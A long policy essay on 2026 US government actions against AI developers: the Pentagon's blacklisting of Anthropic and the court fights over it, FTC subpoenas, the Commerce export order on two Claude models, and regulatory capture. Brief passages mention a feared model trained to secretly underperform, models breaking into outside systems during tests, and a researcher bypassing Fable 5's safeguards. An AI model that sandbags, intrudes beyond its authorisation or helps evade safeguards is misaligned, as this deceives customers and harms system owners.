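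On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

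The lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan wrote in March that the ultimatum was probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history, even though the administration had promised to deregulate. The two threats also contradicted each other, since the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for some, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred all companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Over the following days the Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies stopped using Claude. More than a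 hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

The administration had apparently dropped the Defense Production Act threat by then, as Lawfare reported, so nobody has tested in court whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to give in.

### The Pentagon's case against a vendor's limits

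Hegseth's main argument was that decisions about lawful uses of force belong to people accountable to the public, not to "unelected tech executives". Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, and courts enforce them. Supporters of a state veto over AI companies make nearly the same argument about releasing dangerous models, so anyone who finds their argument convincing should also take Hegseth's seriously.

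The second argument is practical. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, testified that the company's leaders once suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. An officer responding to an attack might have only minutes, and the military can hardly plan an operation that depends on reaching an executive by phone. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an actual operation. Anthropic told the Pentagon that it had no objection to that use, but commanders might still wonder whether it would object the next time.

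The government's third argument was that, because a model is a black box, a company with strong moral views about war could train its next version to refuse or underperform without telling the customer. This distrust does not depend on anyone at Anthropic being disloyal. The company says openly that it trains Claude to have values, and the Pentagon cannot determine what those values are by examining the weights.

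A general might reasonably conclude from this that the Pentagon should buy its AI elsewhere. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could switch suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the transition. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms even for classified work.

The arguments give much less support to the administration's other actions. Whether a maker of aircraft parts uses Claude for payroll has no bearing on who commands the military. The limits were also weaker than "veto" suggests. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of blocking a use, so it could enforce the limits only through a contract.

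The democratic argument also assumes that the law keeps up with the technology. Congress has passed few rules on military AI, so "all lawful uses" permits many uses that voters never considered. Rozenshtein reasonably concludes that Congress should set the limits, rather than the Pentagon or Anthropic.

### Two laws and two opposite rulings

Two courts heard the dispute because Hegseth had labelled Anthropic under two laws. One, from 2010, was meant to stop foreign spies and saboteurs from tampering with military computers. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader, and a company must challenge an exclusion under it in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March.

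In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures within three weeks and ruled against most of them permanently in August. She found that the administration had punished Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had raised the supply-chain label only after the disagreement became public, the penalties came the day after Amodei's statement, and Michael, in his memo justifying the label, complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond, because the government had shown no urgency.

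Lin's third ground was the 2010 law itself, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. She took this to mean covert acts, not a company arguing openly about contract terms. The law also requires the secretary to explain why milder measures would not work, but Hegseth had only asserted that they wouldn't, in six identical letters to congressional committees. The government conceded that no statute authorised his order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

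The administration's conduct damaged its case. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might use backdoors to alter Claude during a battle, but the government backed away from that claim after the company showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that "we are very close here". In April, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new hacking model, Mythos. Lin thought that these actions, along with the earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act, were inconsistent with a sincere fear of sabotage.

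Lin granted Anthropic only part of what it sought. She rejected its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

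Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk of the kind the law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The main reason, quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), was that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design so that it would not do work the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised by contract. The answer on free speech, as summarised in the title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation* (2026), was that the label came from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms, not from what it said. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether the company's conduct met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

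The courts differed partly because the two laws are worded differently. The 2010 law requires an adversary, while the 2018 law covers manipulation of a product by any person. The judges also focused on different questions. Lin examined the administration's motive and found that it wanted to make an example of a critic. Katsas mainly considered whether a reasonable official could have shared the Pentagon's stated fear, a test officials can nearly always meet when the product is a black box. The government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other such model, so if the fear is reasonable for Claude, it would probably also be reasonable for a rival whose maker disagreed with the Pentagon.

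The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body that had supported Anthropic in the case, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

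In late November 2026, the Pentagon could still remove Claude from its systems and forbid its contractors to use Claude in defence work. It could not enforce the wider boycott, and Lin's ruling had undone most of the government-wide ban.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling weakens one of the better arguments against a state veto, that a judge can easily recognise the misuse of a crude tool. One judge did recognise it, but two others, considering the same dispute under a broader law, let the exclusion stand. The Pentagon had also given itself 180 days to remove Claude, and that period ended in early September, before the appeals court ruled.

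### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can also use its existing powers to investigate developers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

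The commission needs no new law for this, because it can already investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. It cannot simply forbid a company to release a model, but investigations are expensive, and companies often settle by accepting an order that governs their conduct for 20 years. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how its models are designed. A Title I order to retrain Claude would have required roughly the same kind of change, but in a settlement Anthropic might agree to it without a court deciding whether the government could require it.

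Both companies' models had broken into outside systems during tests, which a regulator should investigate. OpenAI also received a subpoena, even though it had resolved its differences with the Pentagon, and this counts against the suspicion that the inquiry is a punishment for Anthropic. The danger is that a president could persuade the commission to treat a developer leniently in return for a favour. Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025, so a president would have fewer people to persuade.

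### Whether a formal veto would add anything

One reading of these events is that a veto would be redundant. *The Cairo Review* argues that control over a developer arrives gradually, through contracts, reporting duties and access to secure systems, long before anyone proposes a takeover. The administration excluded Anthropic from defence work under a law written with other suppliers in mind, and an appeals court approved. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warned that blacklisting Anthropic would also show many other companies what the government was willing to do. On this reading, anyone who fears presidential control should worry about the existing powers rather than a veto.

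The other reading is that legal uncertainty protected Anthropic, and that a formal veto would remove that uncertainty. The administration threatened to use the Defense Production Act but never did. It also tried a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, but Lin struck down the boycott and most of the ban. Nine months after the ultimatum, Anthropic was still in court and had not signed the Pentagon's terms, and it had since sold shares to the public.

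The bargaining model that explains the price of a licence also gives a rough estimate of how legal doubt changes that price. An official with an unquestioned right to refuse a harmless project worth 10 to the company gets 5. If a court would quickly overturn the refusal half the time, the company can expect 5 from fighting, so a deal gains it at most another 5, and the official gets 2.5. A broad and clear veto from Congress would restore the price to 5. But if Congress limited the grounds for refusal, and a company facing an unrelated demand could win a quick appeal nine times in ten, the price would fall to 0.5. A clear law can therefore strengthen either the official or the company, depending on whether it grants a broad veto or limits it.

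These numbers depend on a quick ruling. Anthropic got one in California, but it waited more than six months for a decision in Washington and then lost.

The second reading is more convincing about the powers the Pentagon used, since they mostly concern what the government buys and from whom. They could not stop an ordinary American business from using Claude. The export controls that the Commerce Department placed on two Anthropic models in June came much closer to a veto over releases and are better evidence that a president already has one.

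Legal doubt was probably not Anthropic's only protection, however. The company could survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, though the loss was painful, and Amodei could offer to help the military move to another supplier. A developer cannot make such an offer to an official who controls whether it may release its next model.

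## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreigner could use its two most advanced models without a government licence, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The order was in force for 18 days. The US government had never openly come so close to vetoing a frontier model. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that Washington has enormous power over such models but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it.

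### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards so that Anthropic can sell it to the public, while Mythos 5 lacks some of them and went only to a limited group of customers. Officials worried mainly about the model's skill at hacking.

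*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about it. Amazon also builds AI models, so its role raises a question about rivals' influence.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model without a licence, whether they were abroad or in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said that the government had given no specific details of its concern. Anthropic believed the reported weakness had prompted the letter, and considered that weakness minor.

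Anthropic's older models stayed available. The company said it shut off the two new ones for Americans too because it could not tell in real time which users were foreign, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Reddie suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, presumably by making American customers feel the order's effects.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June reporters learned of a new letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of "trusted partners", which included large American companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and customers began to regain access the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US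 lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

The order applied to employees, so it affected what happened inside Anthropic as well as what the company sold. A golden share with the usual list of vetoes could not have done that. But the order would have done little to stop a chief executive from misusing the model with a team of American citizens. A developer that verified its customers' citizenship could also have kept selling to Americans.

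### A private letter with the force of a rule

The Commerce Department publishes a list of items that companies need a licence to export. Its regulations also forbid exports of unlisted items for certain purposes, such as making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An exporter must normally judge whether a sale would serve one of those purposes. With an is-informed letter, the department makes that judgement for one exporter, while other companies may go on exporting similar items.

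The department does not have to publish a draft or invite comments, because Congress exempted export controls from the usual rule-making procedure. Few officials need to agree, either. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, has said that such letters need no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, S&P Global reported. Those departments do review licence applications.

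Regulators have a sensible reason to act privately and fast, since a proposed rule gives buyers time to stock up before it takes effect. In 2022 the department wrote to chip companies before publishing broad restrictions on sales to China that October, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending ‘Is-Informed’ Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). The department soon followed those letters with a public rule for the whole industry, but it withdrew its demand to Anthropic.

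The government did not publish the June letter or its legal basis, though lawyers later quoted parts of the text. According to an essay in Just Security, a website on national security law, the most likely authority was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. This power fits chip sales to a foreign weapons laboratory better than it fits Fable 5, since the reported problem was hacking.

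### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Anthropic's customers send text to computers that run Claude and get text back, usually through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. They do not receive a copy of the model's weights. To defend its letter, the government would have to show that the model is "technology" under the export laws, and that letting foreigners use it "releases" that technology to them.

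Both claims are open to challenge. The 2018 law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, such as a product or software. Mayer Brown (2026) points out that the letter did not identify anything for which Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were necessary. The law firm adds that the department had consistently not treated the use of cloud software as an export, as long as no technology or source code was transferred.

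The department stated that position most clearly in a 2014 opinion, which concluded that a provider was not exporting software when customers used its program online without downloading it. In 2009 the department had decided that a company renting out computing power was not the exporter of what its customers made with it. These opinions helped online software companies grow without treating every customer interaction as a possible export, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

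The government's best reply is that the opinions dealt with particular facts and were never meant as a complete set of rules, as Latham & Watkins accepts. A model that can find and exploit flaws in other people's software gives a foreign user a new ability, even without access to the weights, whereas an accounting program does the same job wherever its user lives.

An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog examines a stronger version of this argument, based on the model's answers. If an answer contained controlled information, the developer would be releasing that information to the user. Export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which would explain why the order covered Anthropic's own staff. But the essay notes that Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention individual answers or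 name any controlled information in them. The department has also said that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release.

Congress was already considering a bill to close the gap. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate foreigners' use of American technology over a network. In March the bill was in a Senate committee. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate version, said that under current law the department had no authority to require a licence to train AI models remotely on American chips.

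A developer could cite this as evidence that Congress had not yet granted the power Lutnick used. It is suggestive at best, because a senator's opinion in 2025 does not determine what a 2018 law means, and the bill's supporters were thinking mainly of chips. Passing the bill would not necessarily protect developers. The commerce secretary would only have to determine that use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, so the bill could give a similar order a firmer legal basis without setting a threshold for how dangerous a model must be.

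The department could have used the public list instead. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that the department could, in principle, have avoided the question of what counts as an export by giving the models their own classification. A classification normally describes a kind of item, so it would probably have covered any rival's model that fitted the description and given other companies a reason to object if it was unreasonable.

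The Biden administration had added the weights of some advanced models to the list as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce that rule, according to the GAO, Congress's auditing agency. The administration gave up controls on a class of models, and a year later imposed controls on two models from one company.

### What Anthropic could have done about it

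A company that receives an is-informed letter can apply for the licence. In Anthropic's case, the Defense Department would have been among the reviewers, three months after it excluded the company from military work. The regulations also allow an appeal within the Commerce Department to the under secretary, Kessler, who has publicly defended the order.

The company's remaining option is to sue on the narrow grounds Congress has left open. If it argued that the department had exceeded its powers, doubt about what "release" means might help the government. Judges are reluctant to find that officials acted without authority unless they plainly did, so an arguable reading of the law may be enough.

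A constitutional claim would probably depend on motive. When Judge Lin ruled against the Pentagon in March, she relied on what officials had written and said. Anthropic had much less evidence in June, when the letter gave no specific account of the danger. It also had little time, because the Commerce Department's order lasted only about as long as Judge Lin had taken to act, almost three weeks.

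Executives would be rash to ignore such a letter while waiting for a ruling, because a wilful violation of the export-control law can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Such severe penalties are harder to justify when a company cannot be sure that the law covers what it is doing, though supporters of a state veto can rightly point out that a developer expecting to earn billions from a dangerous model would ignore a small fine.

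### The voluntary scheme Trump had just signed

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that let developers choose whether to have the government examine their new models. He was supposed to sign an earlier version on 21 May. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Trump called off the ceremony when executives were already on their way to the White House. Trump told reporters he didn't want to do anything that would get in the way of America's lead over China.

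David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised Trump on AI until March, had lobbied against the order, as had Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary tests would become a licensing system in practice, and that a later administration could easily make them compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the plan.

Trump signed a revised text in private on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies only two notable changes. The government would have up to 30 days with a model instead of 90, and the commerce secretary would be among the officials consulted.

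The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave security agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together.

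The final text left out much of what a licensing law would normally contain. It set no penalty for developers that declined to take part, gave companies no rights they could enforce in court, and included no published standard. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify, because the tests are classified.

One clause provides that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. The order itself therefore creates no such power, but a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, and Lutnick used one of those.

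The voluntary scheme could not have spared Anthropic the June letter, because the agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme. Anthropic says it had already cooperated informally, testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations in the weeks before the launch. The department may have acted on something officials learned after those tests, but other developers could still conclude that early cooperation offers little protection.

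### OpenAI delays GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the public release of its new model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed on 26 June to start with a small group of government-approved partners, according to CP24's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026). Sam Altman told staff that officials were approving access customer by customer, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). OpenAI said that this should not become the normal way to release models and that it hoped to make GPT-5.6 widely available within weeks.

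The news reports describe a request, not an export-control order. Officials could ask rather than order because OpenAI had not yet released the model, so nobody would lose access to it. OpenAI may have agreed because it shared their concern. It also knew that Lutnick had just taken a competitor's best products off the market with a letter, so it had reason to expect that refusing would hurt its business.

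The request to OpenAI went further than the order against Anthropic in one respect. Export controls apply to foreigners, but OpenAI let the government choose among American customers too. It did so without any known legal order that a customer or competitor could have challenged.

The request also annoyed some of Trump's allies. Sacks warned that the United States would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that he supported clear regulation but that it was hard to build with "a moving target".

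### Evidence for a security check

The administration had a specific safety concern, and it restored access. Kessler insisted that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." When questioners asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The sequence in which access returned makes sense if officials were worried about hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it came back first because it went only to organisations the government trusted. Fable 5 was for the general public, so the reliability of its safeguards mattered more. Lutnick wrote in late June that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place for the trusted partners. This suggests that Anthropic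 improved something to officials' satisfaction, but Lutnick did not publicly explain what had changed or how anyone had tested it.

The treatment of OpenAI also weakens the suspicion that officials were merely targeting Anthropic. They limited the release of GPT-5.6, which they reportedly considered about as capable as the restricted models, even though OpenAI was on good terms with the Pentagon.

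The strongest evidence against a hidden bargain is that Anthropic had still not signed the Pentagon's terms in late November. If the administration had used the order to make the company accept them, Anthropic would presumably have signed in the summer. Officials could still have obtained some smaller favour.

### Evidence for a lever

Officials can use their right to refuse consent to make demands when four conditions are present, and three of them were present in June. Anthropic needed a licence, it was losing business while it waited, and the department could keep it waiting without giving reasons. The fourth condition is that officials can trade their consent for something unrelated. The secrecy would have made such a trade easy, but there is no public evidence of one.

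Anthropic was also an unusually convenient target. The administration had been in conflict with it for months over military use of Claude. Before the June letter, the White House had reportedly stopped the company from giving an earlier version of Mythos to more customers. Kahn wrote in May that officials had not applied the same scrutiny to OpenAI's programme for sharing GPT-5.5, which tests by OpenAI and the UK government found almost as capable as Mythos. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 came only after critics had begun to ask why Anthropic was the only company affected, so they don't fully resolve the complaint about unequal scrutiny.

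Anthropic also argued that other publicly available models could do what the Amazon researcher had gotten Fable 5 to do. If that is right, restricting Fable 5 alone did little for security. The company had an interest in making this argument, but government testers could have checked it by trying the same tasks on the other models.

The order also gave the president something to withhold from foreign governments. It applied to allies as well as adversaries, and Trump refused the British prime minister's request for an exemption, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. The refusal does not show that he wanted anything in exchange, and a flaw in the safeguards could be as dangerous in London as anywhere else. But if the department had later exempted trusted British organisations, the president could have asked Britain for something in return.

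### Facts that would decide between the two readings

Officials can sincerely fear a model and still enjoy the power they gain by restricting it, so the outcome alone will not settle the matter, but the facts in this table would help.

| Fact | Would suggest a check | Would suggest a lever | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The department's evaluation of the risk | Officials tested the weakness before they sent the letter | They did no tests, or did them afterwards | No, though Kessler says there was an evaluation |
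| How rivals' models did on the same tasks | Fable 5 was clearly more dangerous | Rivals' models did as well and stayed on sale | Only Anthropic's account |
| What officials asked for first | Anthropic refused to fix the problem voluntarily | They never asked | No |
| What Anthropic did to regain access | It only improved its safeguards | It also made unrelated concessions | Partly, from quotations of Lutnick's letters |
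| Messages between Commerce, the White House and the Pentagon | They discuss hacking | They discuss the company's lawsuits or politics | No |

Members of Congress reportedly asked the department for several of these facts, including the technical evaluations, the legal authority and the criteria for restoring access. The department has no general duty to publish them. BIS, its export-control bureau, says the department's regulations keep what companies disclose in licence applications confidential unless senior Commerce officials approve its release. This protects trade secrets but can also keep the public from seeing a bad deal.

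A lawsuit would probably have revealed more evidence. Much of the public evidence about the Pentagon's motives comes from memos and emails in the court record. Anthropic got its products back online by settling the June dispute quickly, but the public lost its best chance to see similar records from the Commerce Department.

On the evidence available, the order looks more like a clumsy security measure than an attempt at extortion. The department identified a plausible danger, restored the lower-risk access first and ended the controls within three weeks. The case for seeing the order as leverage rests mainly on what a less scrupulous official could do with the same procedure. That official could send the same letter, give the same vague reason and lift the controls after a private conversation, and outsiders would see almost exactly what they saw in June.

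### Since June

The public does not know whether the department has sent such a letter to another AI developer. Nobody has to announce one, and a company that received one before a launch could postpone the product. The public found out about the June letter because Anthropic had to explain why a model already on sale had disappeared.

The department has kept the power. Lutnick reserved the government's rights when he eased the controls. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, concludes from this that he deferred the risk of further action instead of removing it. The firm advised companies that buy AI services to specify in their contracts who would bear the losses if the government intervened again.

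On 29 September the White House announced a new executive order along with the industry's voluntary accord, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But an executive order cannot repeal the 2018 law, so only Congress or the courts can take the power away from a future commerce secretary.

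## Whether established AI companies would capture the veto

Before the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, Amazon, a competitor, warned the administration about a flaw in one of them. Officials might use a veto to make demands of companies, but companies might also influence officials to hold back a rival or approve their own products. If companies did this often, the veto would strengthen the private power it is supposed to limit.

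### From Stigler to a stricter test

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually seek regulation because the state can pay them subsidies, keep out new competitors, suppress substitutes and fix prices. Such a favour is worth a lot to a few firms, which will spend money to get it, and costs each customer so little that hardly anyone campaigns against it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and had not let a new major airline start since its creation in 1938.

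But a rule can benefit a large company without being captured. Food-safety laws, for example, help both careful producers and their customers. The Harvard scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture has to say what the public interest requires, then show that policy has moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and did something that could have caused it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be without the regulation, while weak capture only reduces the regulation's benefit, so a weakly captured veto might still be worth having.

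### Money, staff and knowledge

The simplest way to capture a veto is to make approval expensive. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's sales were running at $65 billion a year in August. If testing, lawyers and paperwork cost $50 million per model, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its annual sales on each approval, while a startup with annual sales of $100 million would spend half.

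Staff also move between the companies and the government. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of the centre that now tests models for the Commerce Department. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, later joined Anthropic. An official who hopes for a job at a developer may be reluctant to block its next release. But few people understand frontier models without having worked on them, and a former employee may be harder for developers to fool. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has criticised some of Anthropic's hires, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group. A hire is evidence of a connection, but it doesn't prove that the connection changed a decision.

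Officials who cannot test a model properly depend on what its developer tells them, and the largest companies get more chances to talk to them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that these companies met the government in early August to discuss rules that the public could not read, and that smaller developers complained. A startup that hasn't seen a rule can hardly comply with it or argue against it.

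OpenAI had better access to officials. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that Altman had a "collaborative back and forth" with the commerce and treasury secretaries before the wide release of GPT-5.6 in July. The changes OpenAI made during the talks suggest that officials were supervising the company and not just doing it a favour. Even so, a cabinet secretary cannot negotiate personally with every small developer.

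### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

On 14 October 2025, while he was still at the White House, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said it was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had called AI a "real and mysterious creature".

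Sacks continued to make this accusation after leaving his post. In August 2026 he said that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He argued that models would wait in line for approval while China's developers carried on. In December, Axios reported that he had also called Amodei's November plan for slowing frontier development regulatory capture.

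Clark first replied that Anthropic had revised its views on regulation, and on the need for a federal standard, by working with startups, Gizmodo reported. Amodei also published a statement about the company's cooperation with the administration, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). In August 2026 he gave a fuller answer, saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, according to Kahn. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training spending, or cover only the most advanced models. Amodei agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but he attributed this to the cost of computing.

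Carpenter and Moss's test requires action by the industry, and AI companies have been very active. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and more than OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). MRC Free Speech America says the company also gave $20 million to a political committee that supports restrictions on AI.

Evidence of intent is harder to find. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged from long experience of corporate spin that Amodei and Clark were not faking their concern. The investor Gavin Baker said in August that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker's story is second-hand, so it establishes very little. Sincerity doesn't settle the question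 either, since people can easily come to believe in rules that suit them.

Sacks's charge fails mainly because policy has not shifted in Anthropic's favour. By early December Congress had not created the licensing power that Anthropic wanted, and the administration had twice used older powers against the company. California did pass SB 53, which Anthropic supported and OpenAI opposed, according to *AI companies policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025). But the law's duties apply only to developers that use enormous amounts of computing, which very few startups do. Sacks may be right about what a future agency would do, but he has not shown that Anthropic has captured anything so far.

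### Why the leading companies now want rules

Sacks could point out that Anthropic is no longer alone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by mid-July 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all published proposals for outside testing and for a body that could limit access to dangerous models. Amodei wanted binding reviews from the start, while Demis Hassabis would begin with voluntary ones. Altman proposed an international forum that would certify companies and countries and use access to markets and models to make them comply. In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing. Two years earlier, the major AI companies had opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill.

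This is roughly what Stigler would have expected of firms that had pulled ahead of their competitors. But models had also become much better at hacking, which gave the companies a reason to change their minds. They also had a more selfish reason, unrelated to keeping out rivals, which was that a statute could protect them from an unpredictable president. *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that after the export controls on Anthropic and the delay to GPT-5.6, executives told Politico they wanted a formal system.

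The suspicion of capture is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about them, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies that keep their own models closed would benefit if open ones faced more scrutiny. Exempting small developers would not solve this problem, because an exempt startup might build its product on a large company's open model, which a veto could take away. Open models do pose a real danger, though, since their release is permanent. Officials could reduce the suspicion by publishing the levels of risk at which they would refuse open and closed models, with reasons for any difference.

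Companies can also capture a regulator by weakening it, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture. The best candidate from 2026 is the order on voluntary testing that Trump shelved in May and signed in June with a much shorter review. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had phoned him to argue that the original 90-day review would slow American developers in the race with China, according to R&D World. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that build AI models, and the rule then changed in the direction they wanted.

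Whether the change served the public interest is still in dispute. Someone who thinks a long review would mostly help China will say it did. Even so, this episode meets more of Carpenter and Moss's test than anything Sacks has alleged about Anthropic.

### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

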